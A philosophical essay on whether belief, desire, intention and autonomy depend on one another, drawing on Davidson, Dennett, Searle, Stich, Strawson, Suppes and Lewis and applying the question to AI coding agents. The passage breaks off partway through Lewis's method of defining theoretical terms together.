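# Belief, desire, intention and autonomy: whether the concepts depend on one another, and what follows for machines

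## The four concepts and what it means for concepts to depend on each other

Belief, desire and intention are the states of mind that people cite most often when they explain what somebody did. A woman catches the early train because she believes that the later one is slow, wants to be on time and intends to speak first at a meeting. Autonomy means running one's own affairs, and most philosophical accounts of it draw on the other three concepts. Philosophers disagree about whether these concepts come as a set, so that nothing could have beliefs without also having desires, or govern itself without having both. The disagreement matters in practice because people routinely describe computer programs in the same words, and anyone who says that a program believes something may also be committed to saying that it has desires.

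Coding agents are a convenient case. They use a large language model (an AI system that produces text) to read, write and run software over many steps. Silas Alberti, who leads research at the software company Cognition, tests such models in his company's agent, Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he recalled asking Devin, then running on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, to keep going until he woke up. He said that by morning it had been running for eight hours and had made real progress. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a longer run, in which coding agents went through more than 70 loops of planning, coding and testing over several days and produced a playable shooting game without human help.

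People readily describe AI agents in mental terms. In Anthropic's account of Alberti's work, earlier models "get confused", while Fable 5 "said what it didn't know" and, before a database migration, stated the conditions "it would hold itself to". Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later model as "more willing to question inherited conclusions". Few colleagues would find it odd if an engineer read an agent's overnight log and reported that the agent thinks the fault is in the date parser, wants the tests to pass, plans to rewrite the parser first, and is fully autonomous.

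Some of the ease comes from grammar. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that active verbs such as "say" encourage readers to take the grammatical subject for an intentional speaker. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used a language model to search texts for human-like descriptions of AI, with "the AI thinks" and "the chatbot wants to help" given as typical examples in the instructions. It put sentences that only present the system as acting independently, such as "AI creates content", in a separate category. The fact that people use such descriptions doesn't show whether they are true, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start. Whether "it thinks" commits the engineer to "it wants" depends on what the words mean.

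### Working definitions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. The word doesn't imply doubt or active reflection. Most people, for example, believe that they have heads but seldom think about it. Belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition, which is the sort of thing a sentence expresses. Desire and intention are also propositional attitudes. If one engineer believes that the tests will pass and another only wants them to, they have different attitudes to the same proposition.

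The difference between belief and desire is usually called direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief has to match the world, whereas the world has to match a desire. Someone who believes a fault is in the date parser is mistaken if the fault is elsewhere. If the tests fail, someone who wanted them to pass hasn't made that kind of mistake, but simply hasn't got what they wanted.

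Direction of fit leaves open what a desire does. On the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a simple version, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The entry also gives a counterexample: a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version on which to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* is likely to bring it about. This version defines desire partly in terms of belief, so anyone who accepts it must also accept that only something capable of belief can have desires.

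The repair isn't necessary, however. Some philosophers define desire as a disposition to feel pleasure when one seems to have the desired thing, and Galen Strawson argued on this basis that creatures with no disposition to act could still have desires. Others define desire by what appears good to the subject, what keeps drawing its attention, or what drives a certain kind of learning. Whether desire needs belief thus depends partly on which theory of desire is right, and a working definition should not settle that in advance. Here a desire is a state that is satisfied only if the world matches it, and that usually moves its holder to try to make the world match.

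Intention settles what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three guises of intention: an intention for the future (to finish the migration by Friday), the intention with which someone acts (editing a file in order to fix a fault), and acting intentionally as opposed to by accident. Bratman (1987) built an influential theory on the future-directed kind, treating intentions as elements of partial plans that feed into later reasoning. Future-directed intention also differs most plainly from desire. Someone can keep wanting both to lose weight and to eat the ice cream. Once she intends to skip the ice cream, she has settled the question, at least until something makes her reopen it, and she can start thinking about what to have instead.

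"Autonomy" has two senses that have little in common. Engineers usually mean operational autonomy, which is working for some time without a person's intervention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the word for the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. As an imperfect proxy, it measures how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, ran before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The same program gains operational autonomy when its user stops checking its actions. By default a person approves each action, but new users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%.

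Autonomy can mean operating without supervision or governing oneself. Self-government, the usual philosophical sense, means directing one's conduct by desires, values or plans that are one's own. Harry Frankfurt's version, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is "acting on a desire with which the agent identifies". A smoker who loathes his craving and gives in to it fails to do this. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A dishwasher runs unattended for two hours but does not govern itself, while an employee who consults her manager ten times a day may be living exactly as she has chosen. Writers still slide between the two senses. Anthropic's explanation of high autonomy includes an agent that "makes its own decisions about what to do and how to do it", but measuring how long an agent runs unsupervised cannot show whether its decisions are its own.

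### Three claims that go by the name of holism

Philosophers who think attitudes come in sets often call their view "holism", but they use the word for different claims that don't imply one another.

Attitude holism is the thesis that having one kind of attitude requires having other kinds. For instance, a creature with beliefs must also have some desires, but it need not have a matching desire for every belief. The opposite view, atomism, is that a system could have beliefs without any other kind of attitude.

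Content holism concerns what a particular belief or desire is about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but Ani also thinks that whales are fish, while Sanjay knows they are not. A content holist will say that their beliefs about salmon therefore differ slightly, because they mean different things by "fish". The argument for this is a slippery slope. If Ani's other views became strange enough (suppose she thought that a fish was any animal in regular contact with Martians), she would clearly no longer share Sanjay's belief, and there seems to be no natural point at which they stop sharing it. A critic can reply that Shakespeare and a modern physician both believed that blood is red, despite all their other disagreements. Holists need to explain which differences matter, and the encyclopedia records no influential attempt to do so.

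A different claim is that nobody can have just one belief. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore coined "anatomistic" for properties that nothing can have alone. Being a letter of an alphabet is an example, since a mark is a letter only as a member of a system of letters. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, pointed out that even a strong version of this claim falls short of content holism, because the fact that a thinker must have many beliefs doesn't show that the content of each depends on the content of the others.

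Ludwig then gave content holism an exact and extreme form. On this version, a thinker who has one thought of any kind has very many of that kind, and the content of each depends in part on the content of all the others. Adding one belief would therefore change all the rest, so nobody could learn something new and keep any old belief, and two people could share one belief only if they shared them all. Ludwig argued that the doctrine contradicts itself, and doubted that anyone had seriously held it. On a milder view, which he called molecularism, contents come in groups, so believing anything about salmon requires some beliefs about animals or water, but not any particular full set.

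Under Ludwig's definition, content holism ties beliefs only to other beliefs and desires only to other desires, so even its most extreme form leaves open whether a believer must want anything. A creature with ten thousand interlocking beliefs and no desires would satisfy content holism but refute attitude holism. A creature with exactly one belief and one desire might be compatible with attitude holism but would break the rule that a believer must have many beliefs. Refuting content holism therefore would not show that a machine could have beliefs without desires, and showing that a model's beliefs fit together would not show that the model has desires.

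### Kinds of dependence

Dependence can run in one direction. A widow must have been married, but many people marry and never become widows. Buying and selling depend on each other, since every sale is also a purchase. Mutual dependence consists of two one-way links, and an argument for one does not establish the other. Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, which *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes as a standard statement, make each concept depend on the other. To desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief, along with one's others, were true.

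A link can also be constitutive or merely evidential. It is constitutive when it is part of what a state is, so that nothing could have that state without the other. It is evidential when one state is good but defeasible evidence of another. For example, an observer who sees a man pick up an umbrella can infer that he believes it will rain only by assuming that he wants to stay dry, and can infer that he wants to stay dry only by assuming that he believes it will rain. Observers therefore have to work out beliefs and desires together, but that doesn't settle whether the man could have one without the other. Ludwig compared the study of comets. Astronomers judge any theory of comets by its fit with all the evidence, but no one concludes that each comet is what it is only in relation to the rest. Much of the apparent support for attitude holism consists of facts about how people find out what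 others think. Moving from those facts to a conclusion about what thinking is requires a further argument, and Donald Davidson offered the best-known one.

Everyone agrees that behaviour is evidence of belief. Dispositionalists go further and identify an attitude with a pattern of tendencies, so they hold that once the tendencies have been fully described, no further step is needed to establish the attitude. Traditional dispositionalists considered only outward behaviour, so they have trouble explaining how a Muscovite in 1937 could think Stalin's purges were wrong and keep quiet about it for the rest of his life. Later dispositionalists also count private tendencies, such as a readiness to feel disapproval.

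Understanding a concept is different from being something it applies to, and dependence at one level need not carry over to the other. Nobody can understand what blindness is without understanding what sight is, yet a person blind from birth has never seen anything. Conversely, nothing can be water without containing hydrogen, but people understood the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen. So even if nobody can understand "belief" without understanding "desire", a machine might still believe things and want nothing. Davidson denied that the two levels are this separate for belief, because he thought a creature needs the concept of belief to have any beliefs.

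### Three accounts of what an attitude is

How these distinctions bear on machines depends on what beliefs and desires are, and three families of answers recur.

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that is best understood by ascribing them. Daniel Dennett counted any system as a believer if ascribing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well, and he accepted that a sophisticated enough chess computer would qualify.

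Representationalists hold that to have a belief or desire is to have an inner representation with the right content and causal role. On this view, two systems that behave exactly alike could differ in whether they believe anything, because their internal processes might differ.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, and not because of what it is made of. Since defining one state this way requires mentioning others, David Lewis proposed defining them all together, as whichever states jointly fit the commonplaces of everyday psychology.

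Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied all three to "language agents", programs that wrap a language model in a larger system with a written memory. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town, and one agent's starting description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. An interpretationist notes that these conversations are very hard to explain without the goal. A representationalist can point to the sentence stating the goal, which is stored in a text file and helps to cause what the agent does. Functionalists may disagree with one another, because the agent fits everyday psychology rather well, as its designers intended, but might not fit roles drawn from an empirical theory of human cognition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that a wide range of theories credit these agents with beliefs and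 desires. This is weaker evidence about whether belief and desire are independent than it looks, because the designers supplied both from the start.

The accounts also differ in how much room they leave for atomism. Interpretationists tend towards holism, because a single ascription explains hardly any behaviour without others. Representationalism seems to leave more room for belief without desire, since it treats beliefs as something like stored sentences, which could exist without any stored desires. But a stored sentence counts as a belief only if it plays a belief-like role, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's description of that role includes readiness for use in deliberation about means to desired ends. If that readiness is essential, belief depends on desire, but if drawing inferences is enough, it may not. Functionalists face the same choice over a rule many of them accept, that believing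 an action will lead to something one wants typically causes an intention to perform it. The rule links belief, desire and intention, though "typically" allows for exceptions.

### Twelve possible links

Four concepts give twelve ordered pairs, so there are twelve possible one-way links. For each link, the table describes the kind of case that would refute it. Some of these cases probably exist, and others may be impossible even in principle. In the table, "autonomy" means self-government. The same links need to be considered separately for operational autonomy, and the dishwasher example suggests that some of the answers will differ.

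| Does having this require… | belief? | desire? | intention? | self-government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | – | a creature that keeps track of facts and wants nothing | an animal that takes food to be near but never settles on a course | a toddler who knows that it is raining |
| **Desire** | a creature with cravings that takes nothing to be the case | – | a creature that follows its strongest urge and never decides anything | a creature that has cravings and endorses none of them |
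| **Intention** | a planner with no view of how things stand | a planner who acts from duty alone and wants nothing | – | a planner who owes every goal to someone else's manipulation |
| **Self-government** | a person who runs her own life while taking nothing to be so | a person who lives by her own values and wants nothing | a person who lives by her own values from moment to moment, without plans | – |

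The evidence has to show which of these links hold and how strong each one is. If the link between belief and desire is constitutive, the engineer who says the agent "thinks" the fault is in the parser has also said, knowingly or not, that the agent wants something. If the link is only evidential, she has given her colleagues a reason to look for desires, but they may find none.

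## The philosophical argument that beliefs, desires and intentions can only be ascribed together

Davidson gave the best-known argument for a constitutive link in *Mental Events* (1970), as part of an attempt to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: that mental events cause physical ones (somebody's decisions helped to sink the *Bismarck*), that wherever there is causation there is a strict law, and that no strict law predicts or explains mental events. He proposed that a mental event with physical causes or effects is itself a physical event, and falls under a strict law only when described in physical terms. To defend this, he had to show that no strict law could connect the vocabulary of belief and desire with that of physics. His claim that attitudes can only be ascribed together was a step towards that conclusion.

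### Why behaviour never isolates one belief

Davidson asked what it would take to define a single belief by behaviour, without using any mental words. A man might be said to believe that there is life on Mars if he produces the sound "Yes" when he hears the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" But a man who knows no English could produce that sound too, so the definition has to require that he understands English. It must also require that he made the sound intentionally, and in response to what the question meant. These conditions are all mental, and Davidson held that every further repair needs another mental condition. He took the regularity of the failures as a sign that no purely behavioural definition exists.

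The failures all occur because attitudes produce behaviour only in combination. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a light switch because he wants the light on and believes the switch will turn it on. Neither attitude alone explains the action, and even together they don't guarantee it. If he also wanted to stay hidden from a prowler he believed was watching the house, he would leave the switch alone. In Davidson's words, beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only "as modified and mediated by further beliefs and desires", and so on without limit.

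For the same reason, generalisations about what people do need qualifications. In Davidson's example, discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides this one. A physicist can check that a chamber is empty before dropping a ball in it, but nobody can check in the same way that no other desire overrides the man's desire for the omelette. Often the best evidence that he wanted it is that he ate it.

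Davidson wrote that this holism is a clue to "the autonomy" of the mental, by which he meant that mental descriptions can't be reduced to physical ones. The word is easy to misread because he also used it for freedom or self-rule at the beginning and end of the essay, where he argued that the absence of strict laws is a necessary condition for seeing action as autonomous. A necessary condition need not be sufficient, so nothing in the essay implies that whatever has beliefs is self-governing.

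### The comparison with length

To show that ascribing an attitude requires a theory of the whole person, Davidson compared it with measuring length. Write L(x, y) for "x is longer than y". Nobody can rank objects by length unless this relation is transitive:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z)

The relation must also be asymmetric, so that if x is longer than y, y is not longer than x. "Heavier than" and "warmer than" obey the same rules, so length needs some content of its own. Davidson supposed that an observable test supplies part of it. Let O(x, y) mean, for instance, that x sticks out beyond y when someone lays them side by side. Then:

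O(x, y) → L(x, y)

Together these rules imply that there can't be three objects a, b and c such that O(a, b), O(b, c) and O(c, a), though observation could seem to show otherwise. The first two observations would make a longer than b and b longer than c, so by transitivity a would be longer than c. But the third would make c longer than a, which asymmetry forbids.

Suppose a surveyor thinks she has found such a trio of rods. If she gives up transitivity, she can no longer apply the concept of length. If she gives up the test, it becomes unclear what she meant by "longer". She could also conclude that the rods weren't rigid and changed between comparisons. Davidson thought it was a mistake to insist that one of these answers must be right. He argued that no single measurement makes sense unless a whole theory holds for the objects measured.

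Davidson claimed that attitudes are similar, in that nobody can intelligibly attribute one to a man without "a viable theory of his beliefs, desires, intentions, and decisions". Norms of reasoning constrain these attributions as transitivity constrains measurements of length. One of the encyclopedia's examples is that anyone who believes *p and q* should also believe *p*. If a man agrees that it is cold and wet but denies that it is wet, his listener is in much the same position as the surveyor. She could decide that he believes a plain contradiction, but if she did this often enough, she would have no use for the word "believes". She will more likely conclude that he misheard, was joking, or means something unusual by "wet".

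Davidson then claimed that the content of an attitude "derives from its place in the pattern". A rod's length, by contrast, does not depend on the lengths of other rods, even if measuring it requires a theory that covers them all. He thus moved from how people ascribe attitudes to what attitudes are, and most of the later dispute is about whether that step is justified.

### Interpreting a stranger

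Davidson's main support for that step came from thinking about how one person could understand another from scratch. His teacher W. V. O. Quine had imagined a visitor to an unfamiliar people who hears a man say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Davidson called his own version of the visitor's task radical interpretation. She has to work out what the man's words mean and what he believes, but her evidence fits more than one combination of the two. "Gavagai" may mean "rabbit", in which case he believes he has seen a rabbit, or it may mean "hare" and he has mistaken the rabbit for one.

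The interpreter assumes, as far as is plausible, that the speaker is right about what is in front of him, and works out the meanings of his words on that basis. This is the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, on which she takes his beliefs to be largely consistent, and a principle of correspondence, on which she takes them to be largely true. *Mental Events* also applies charity to desires. There the interpreter looks for a theory on which the speaker is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by her own standards. She needs a limit like this on his desires, because if she could credit him with any desire at all, she could make almost any belief fit what he does.

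Davidson held that charity is a requirement of interpretation, not mere generosity, because "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about". An interpreter can say that someone is mistaken about rabbits only if that person is right about enough other things for the mistake to be about rabbits.

### Dennett's stance and Searle's Network

Daniel Dennett's version of the argument doesn't require a speaker. He described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. The first two work from its physical make-up or its design, but such a machine is too complicated for either to be much use in practice. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the computer as an opponent that has beliefs and desires and will do what is rational given both. Dennett's test for whether something is a believer is how well this stance predicts its behaviour. Byrne reports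 in *Interpretivism* that Dennett came to hold that to have a particular belief is for that belief to occur in the most predictive interpretation.

The intentional stance needs the concepts of both belief and desire. Dennett made famous the remark that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. That belief explains an early queen move only if the program is trying to win. If the program were built to lose as fast as possible, we would predict from the same belief about good chess that it would leave its queen on its starting square. If having beliefs is only a matter of being predictable by ascribing them, and a belief predicts nothing unless it is paired with a goal, then nothing could have beliefs without desires.

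John Searle also argued that mental states depend on one another, but he did not define them in terms of prediction or interpretation. In *Intentionality* (1983) he considered a man who forms the intention to run for president of the United States. The man must have many beliefs, for example that the country is a republic and holds elections, and many desires, for example that people vote for him. Searle called this web of states the Network. He allowed that perhaps no single state in it is essential. A man could be wrong about how parties choose candidates and still intend to run. But if he had none of these beliefs and desires, nothing would make his intention an intention to run for president. Searle also argued that the Network rests on a Background of abilities and know-how that are not themselves beliefs.

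Searle's example shows more directly than Davidson's why intention depends on other attitudes, because it concerns what the candidate intends, and the conclusion would hold even if nobody tried to interpret him. It gives less support to the claim that belief depends on desire, since a political scientist could know everything the candidate knows about elections without wanting anyone to win.

### Finding out what someone thinks and what thinking is

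Fodor and Lepore, in *Holism* (1992), objected that how people find out about attitudes need not determine what attitudes are. Ludwig made a related point about Davidson's claim that attitudes modify one another's effects without limit. For any set of attitudes that would lead to some action, one can imagine adding another attitude that would lead to a different action, but this does not restrict which attitudes a person can have together. Similarly, where a billiard ball stops depends on every other ball it might hit, but there could be a table with only one ball.

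Davidson had a reply, because he thought interpretation could reveal everything there is to attitudes. He wrote in a later essay that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs. If he was right, and even such an interpreter could never ascribe a belief without also ascribing desires, then nothing has beliefs without desires.

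Byrne found no clear argument for this premise in Davidson or Dennett, and he gave an everyday case against it. A man walking alone in a forest, absorbed in thoughts about one of Quine's books, glimpses a rabbit in long grass, gives no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. For a moment he certainly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but an observer who recorded every movement he ever made would not discover this. She could discover it if she knew what he would have said if he had met a rabbit hunter round the next bend. But neither an anthropologist in the field nor someone who adopts the intentional stance towards a neighbour has access to such facts, and Davidson and Dennett modelled their interpreters on idealised versions of these people.

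The walker has plenty of other beliefs and desires, so he is not a counterexample to attitude holism itself, only to a premise Davidson needed to reach it. Davidson may not have held that premise at full strength. In a 1994 reply to Fodor and Lepore, he denied having argued that every language must be open to radical interpretation, and said only that natural languages can be interpreted this way. Byrne found this hard to reconcile with Davidson's other statements. If Davidson meant it, the existence of a language or mind that no interpreter could understand would not contradict him, but he could not then draw general conclusions about the nature of belief from the interpreter's method.

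Fodor and Lepore also attacked content holism. They argued that if two people can share one belief only by sharing them all, psychology could hardly have laws that cover many people over long periods, as it is supposed to. Ludwig argues that extreme holism contradicts itself, given how people count beliefs. They normally count two beliefs as different only if someone could have one without the other. Perhaps nobody can believe that something is a giraffe without believing that it is an animal, but someone can believe that it is an animal without believing that it is a giraffe, so these are two beliefs. On extreme holism, a person could never have one of his beliefs without the others, so he would count as having only one belief, whereas the doctrine says that he has many.

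Holists have several ways to answer. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, accepted that holism in principle has the problems Fodor and Lepore described, but argued that it can avoid them in practice. Jackman points out that one can be a holist about where words get their content and an atomist about how the meaning of a sentence is built from its parts, as Davidson was. Davidson's holism may also have been modest. In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas, whose own holism is far more sweeping, quotes Davidson's comment that his holism is "mainly a logical constraint".

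The most useful answer is a distinction that Fodor and Lepore themselves drew, between "You can't believe this unless there are other things you believe" and "There are particular other things you must believe in order to believe this". They thought the first, weaker claim had little interest because it doesn't say which other beliefs a person needs. But attitude holism is a claim of this weaker kind, so two people with completely different desires could both meet its requirement and share any number of beliefs. Ludwig's counting argument applies only within one kind of attitude, so a man who wants to be handsome and believes that he is still has two attitudes. Attitude holism therefore survives these objections, but it has much less support without Davidson's premise about interpreters.

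### Mrs T and the lonely belief

Atomists need a case in which someone holds a belief without the other mental states that usually accompany it. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, described what seems at first to be such a case. When he was a child, his family employed a woman he calls Mrs T. As a young woman she had been deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901, and in her sixties she still analysed its political effects. Then she began to lose her memory. She forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, then what a president does, then who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still say that he was assassinated. But she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

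Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all of them said that she didn't. Their answer is awkward for the view that a belief is an inner sentence with the right causal powers, which implies that she still has the belief. Stich pictured such sentences on a tiny screen in the head, from which the disease had erased everything except "McKinley was assassinated". If a doctor could restore the other sentences, the surviving one would combine with them exactly as before, so its causal powers haven't changed.

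A holist can accept the popular verdict and say that her surviving sentence lost its content when the pattern around it disappeared, while an atomist can insist that she still has the belief but can no longer do anything with it. Stich himself warned that intuitions about what someone believes shift with how one asks the question. When his eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was strongly inclined to think that the boy's belief was quite different from the one a physicist expresses in the same words. But when he imagined future scientists with strange new theories of hydrogen and asked whether they shared his belief about why the *Hindenburg* exploded, the natural answer seemed to be yes and no. Stich went on to favour a psychology that gives up on content and deals only with the form of inner sentences, but Aydede (1993) argued that this has the same problem with holism.

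The verdict on Mrs T supports the moderate view that beliefs come in groups. Believing that someone was assassinated requires some grasp of death, but it hardly requires knowing how long a president serves, and it would be odd to say that she lost the belief on the day she forgot that. The case also concerns only how beliefs depend on other beliefs. To test whether belief depends on desire, the story would have to change so that Mrs T keeps her whole memory but stops wanting or caring about anything. She could still explain what an assassination is and name the assassin, and it would be much stranger to deny that she believes McKinley was assassinated than to deny it of the original Mrs T.

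### Creatures that only watch the weather

Galen Strawson's example of the Weather Watchers challenges a different part of the argument. These imaginary creatures are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They believe that clouds are coming and hope for sun, but they can't behave in any way and have no dispositions to do so. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley thinks the example achieves its main aim of refuting the view that wanting something is being disposed to act. Strawson instead tied wanting to pleasant and unpleasant experience.

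People have some desires of this sort. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, lists wanting something in the past to have been different and wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date. Milligan argues that concern for other people can make such wishes serious, even though they may seem too idle to count as real desires. Suppose a man's best friend has spent years on a theory that some strange stuff on a distant planet is nothing but water. The man wants his friend to be right, so he wants the stuff to be water, although he can do nothing to make it so.

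A natural reply is that he would act if he believed he could help, and that this is already a disposition to act. Milligan answers that if any condition may trigger a disposition, then everybody is disposed to create universes, since they would do so if they first became gods. To rule out such cases, Strawson proposed that the triggering conditions can't include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, since it would do so if someone assembled it into an opera-goer. Under this rule, the Weather Watchers still seem to have no disposition to act, because giving them the power to act would turn them into agents. The rule doesn't settle the case of the man and his friend's theory, since he is already an agent, and Milligan argues that people like him require an extra restriction.

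A better reply for attitude holists is that Strawson gave the creatures both beliefs *and* desires. A Watcher that hopes for sun and comes to believe that it will rain is disappointed, so its attitudes still form a pattern, connected by feeling instead of action. The story therefore doesn't show that a creature could have beliefs without desires. If the story is coherent, though, a creature could have both without intentions, and Davidson's interpreter would lack the behaviour she relies on. The story also suggests a further case, a Weather Watcher with no hopes, which keeps track of the clouds but doesn't mind what the weather is. Anyone who accepts Strawson's original creatures will find it hard to say what rules this one out. A holist can't object that its beliefs make no difference to its behaviour, because that was already true of the Watchers that hoped for sun.

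Interpretationists can reject the story and say that there is nothing for such a creature's beliefs to consist in. In *Mental Reality*, Strawson proposed that only beings with experience can have mental properties, and he presented this as an intuition, not an argument. Someone who follows him can separate belief from action, but must then find out whether a machine has experiences before saying that it believes anything.

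### Can experiments isolate an attitude?

Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on decision-making with Davidson in the 1950s, criticised three of Davidson's other essays in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* (Suppes 1985). Those essays contrasted psychology with physics partly on the ground that psychology is holistic. Suppes replied that physics is holistic too, as field theories show, and that physicists also study open systems and rely on probabilistic laws. Even their reports of experiments contain mental language, as when Ernest Rutherford wrote about what "we should expect" a radiation reading to do. Davidson had already conceded in *Mental Events* that interdependence is common to physical theory, and had based the contrast on rationality. But if physics and psychology are holistic in the same sense, holism in ascribing attitudes doesn't show that attitudes are constituted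 by their relations to one another.

Suppes also thought Davidson overstated the difficulty of identifying a single preference. Davidson had described a man who takes an apple when offered an apple and a pear. The man might prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left, and Davidson concluded that an experimenter needs a theory that also interprets the man's speech. Suppes saw this as an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist watching particles in a cloud chamber also has to vary the conditions to rule out other causes of their movement. An experimenter can likewise swap the positions of the fruit or offer a green apple.

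Suppes's example of a serious psychological law was a simple model of learning. A learner is in one of two states, unlearned or learned, and on each trial has a fixed chance *c* of moving from the first to the second and staying there. In the unlearned state the chance of a right answer is *p*, and in the learned state it is 1. The chance of a right answer on trial *n* is then:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹

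If guessing gives the right answer half the time and the chance of learning on each trial is one in four, the probability of a correct answer is 50% on the first trial and about 84% on the fifth. Suppes and a colleague had used the model to study how children learn elementary mathematical concepts. He regarded these concepts as additions to the children's beliefs about the world, and the formula has no term for what the children want.

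A holist will answer that the experimenters took the children's desires for granted. The model fits only children who are trying to give the right answer, just as swapping the fruit reveals a preference only if the man believes he will get to eat what he picks. Evidence about one attitude still depends on assumptions about others, but Suppes was right that this needn't go on without limit in practice. Holding some attitudes fixed to measure another is a normal method, and it can work whether or not the attitudes could exist separately.

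Suppes also objected to Davidson's view that a believer must have the concept of belief, and so must understand language, which excludes animals. He argued that a crawling child forms beliefs about what is feasible well before it can speak, and that a child of 22 months, most of whose utterances are single words, is hard to credit with concepts of truth and error. The link between belief and the *concept* of belief is therefore among the weakest in Davidson's account. Giving it up would not affect the links between belief, desire and intention.

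### Which links are constitutive

The case for a constitutive link is strongest for intention. Nobody can intend to run for president without some beliefs about what that involves. This requirement comes from the content of the intention, so it doesn't depend on who is interpreting the person. Intention also seems to require desire in Davidson's broad sense, which covers any attitude in favour of something. It is less clear whether intention requires desire in a narrower sense, since a candidate might run purely out of duty.

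Desires with elaborate contents depend on belief for the same reason. Wanting to win the nomination, for example, requires some idea of what a nomination is. A bare craving for something sweet may not need any beliefs, and none of these arguments shows that it does. The case of Mrs T is a good reason to think that a belief about assassination needs some other related beliefs, though no fixed set.

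Beliefs and desires seem to be evidence of intentions, but not to require them. People form intentions because of what they believe and want, so an observer who finds beliefs and desires has reason to expect intentions. But people who wish the past had been different don't intend to do anything about it, and the Weather Watchers, if they are possible, never intend anything.

The link from belief to desire is constitutive if interpretationism is true, and otherwise evidential. Davidson's norms of reasoning don't establish a constitutive link, because a rule such as "if you believe *p and q*, believe *p*" connects beliefs only with other beliefs. He needed behaviour to connect beliefs with desires, and he needed the premise about interpreters to move from a fact about explaining behaviour to a fact about belief. An engineer who says that a coding agent thinks the fault is in the date parser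 is therefore committed to its having other beliefs, perhaps about dates and what a parser does. If she accepts Dennett's account of belief, she is also committed to its wanting something. If she thinks beliefs are inner representations, she can leave open whether it wants anything until she says that it *intends* to rewrite the parser.

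## What logic and decision theory show about fixing belief and desire together

Definitions that explain belief partly by desire, and desire partly by belief, look circular. Someone who understood neither word couldn't learn either from a pair of definitions like Stalnaker's. David Lewis, building on an idea of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, showed how to define such terms together without circularity. Ramsey had also worked out how to measure belief and desire together from a person's choices. Neither method proves that nobody could have one attitude without the other, even though both deal with the two together.

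### Defining three terms at once

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, imagined a detective telling the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow the story. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other trio, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. The detective has defined each name by its bearer's part in a story about all three. The definitions are not circular, because the guests already understood all the other words.

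Lewis had set out the logic two years earlier in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*. Write the theory as one long sentence and replace each new term with a variable. Putting "there are some things such that" in front gives what logicians call the theory's Ramsey sentence, which contains only words that people understood before the theory came along. Then let each new term name whatever fills its place, provided that exactly one set of things makes the theory true. If T[t] is the theory and t is its list of new terms, the definition is:

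t = the one x such that T[x]

For everyday psychology, Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes that everybody knows about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour cause one another. A toy version needs only three, each with an unspoken "typically":

1. A fact in plain view causes a person to believe it.
2. Desiring an outcome, and believing that an action would bring it about, together cause a person to intend the action.
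3. Intending an action, and believing that the time for it has come, together cause a person to do it.

With variables in place of the mental words, the theory says that there is exactly one trio of states X, Y and Z such that:

1. A fact in plain view causes a person to be in X towards it.
2. Being in Y towards an outcome, and in X towards the proposition that an action would bring it about, together cause a person to be in Z towards the action.
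3. Being in Z towards an action, and in X towards the proposition that the time for it has come, together cause a person to do it.

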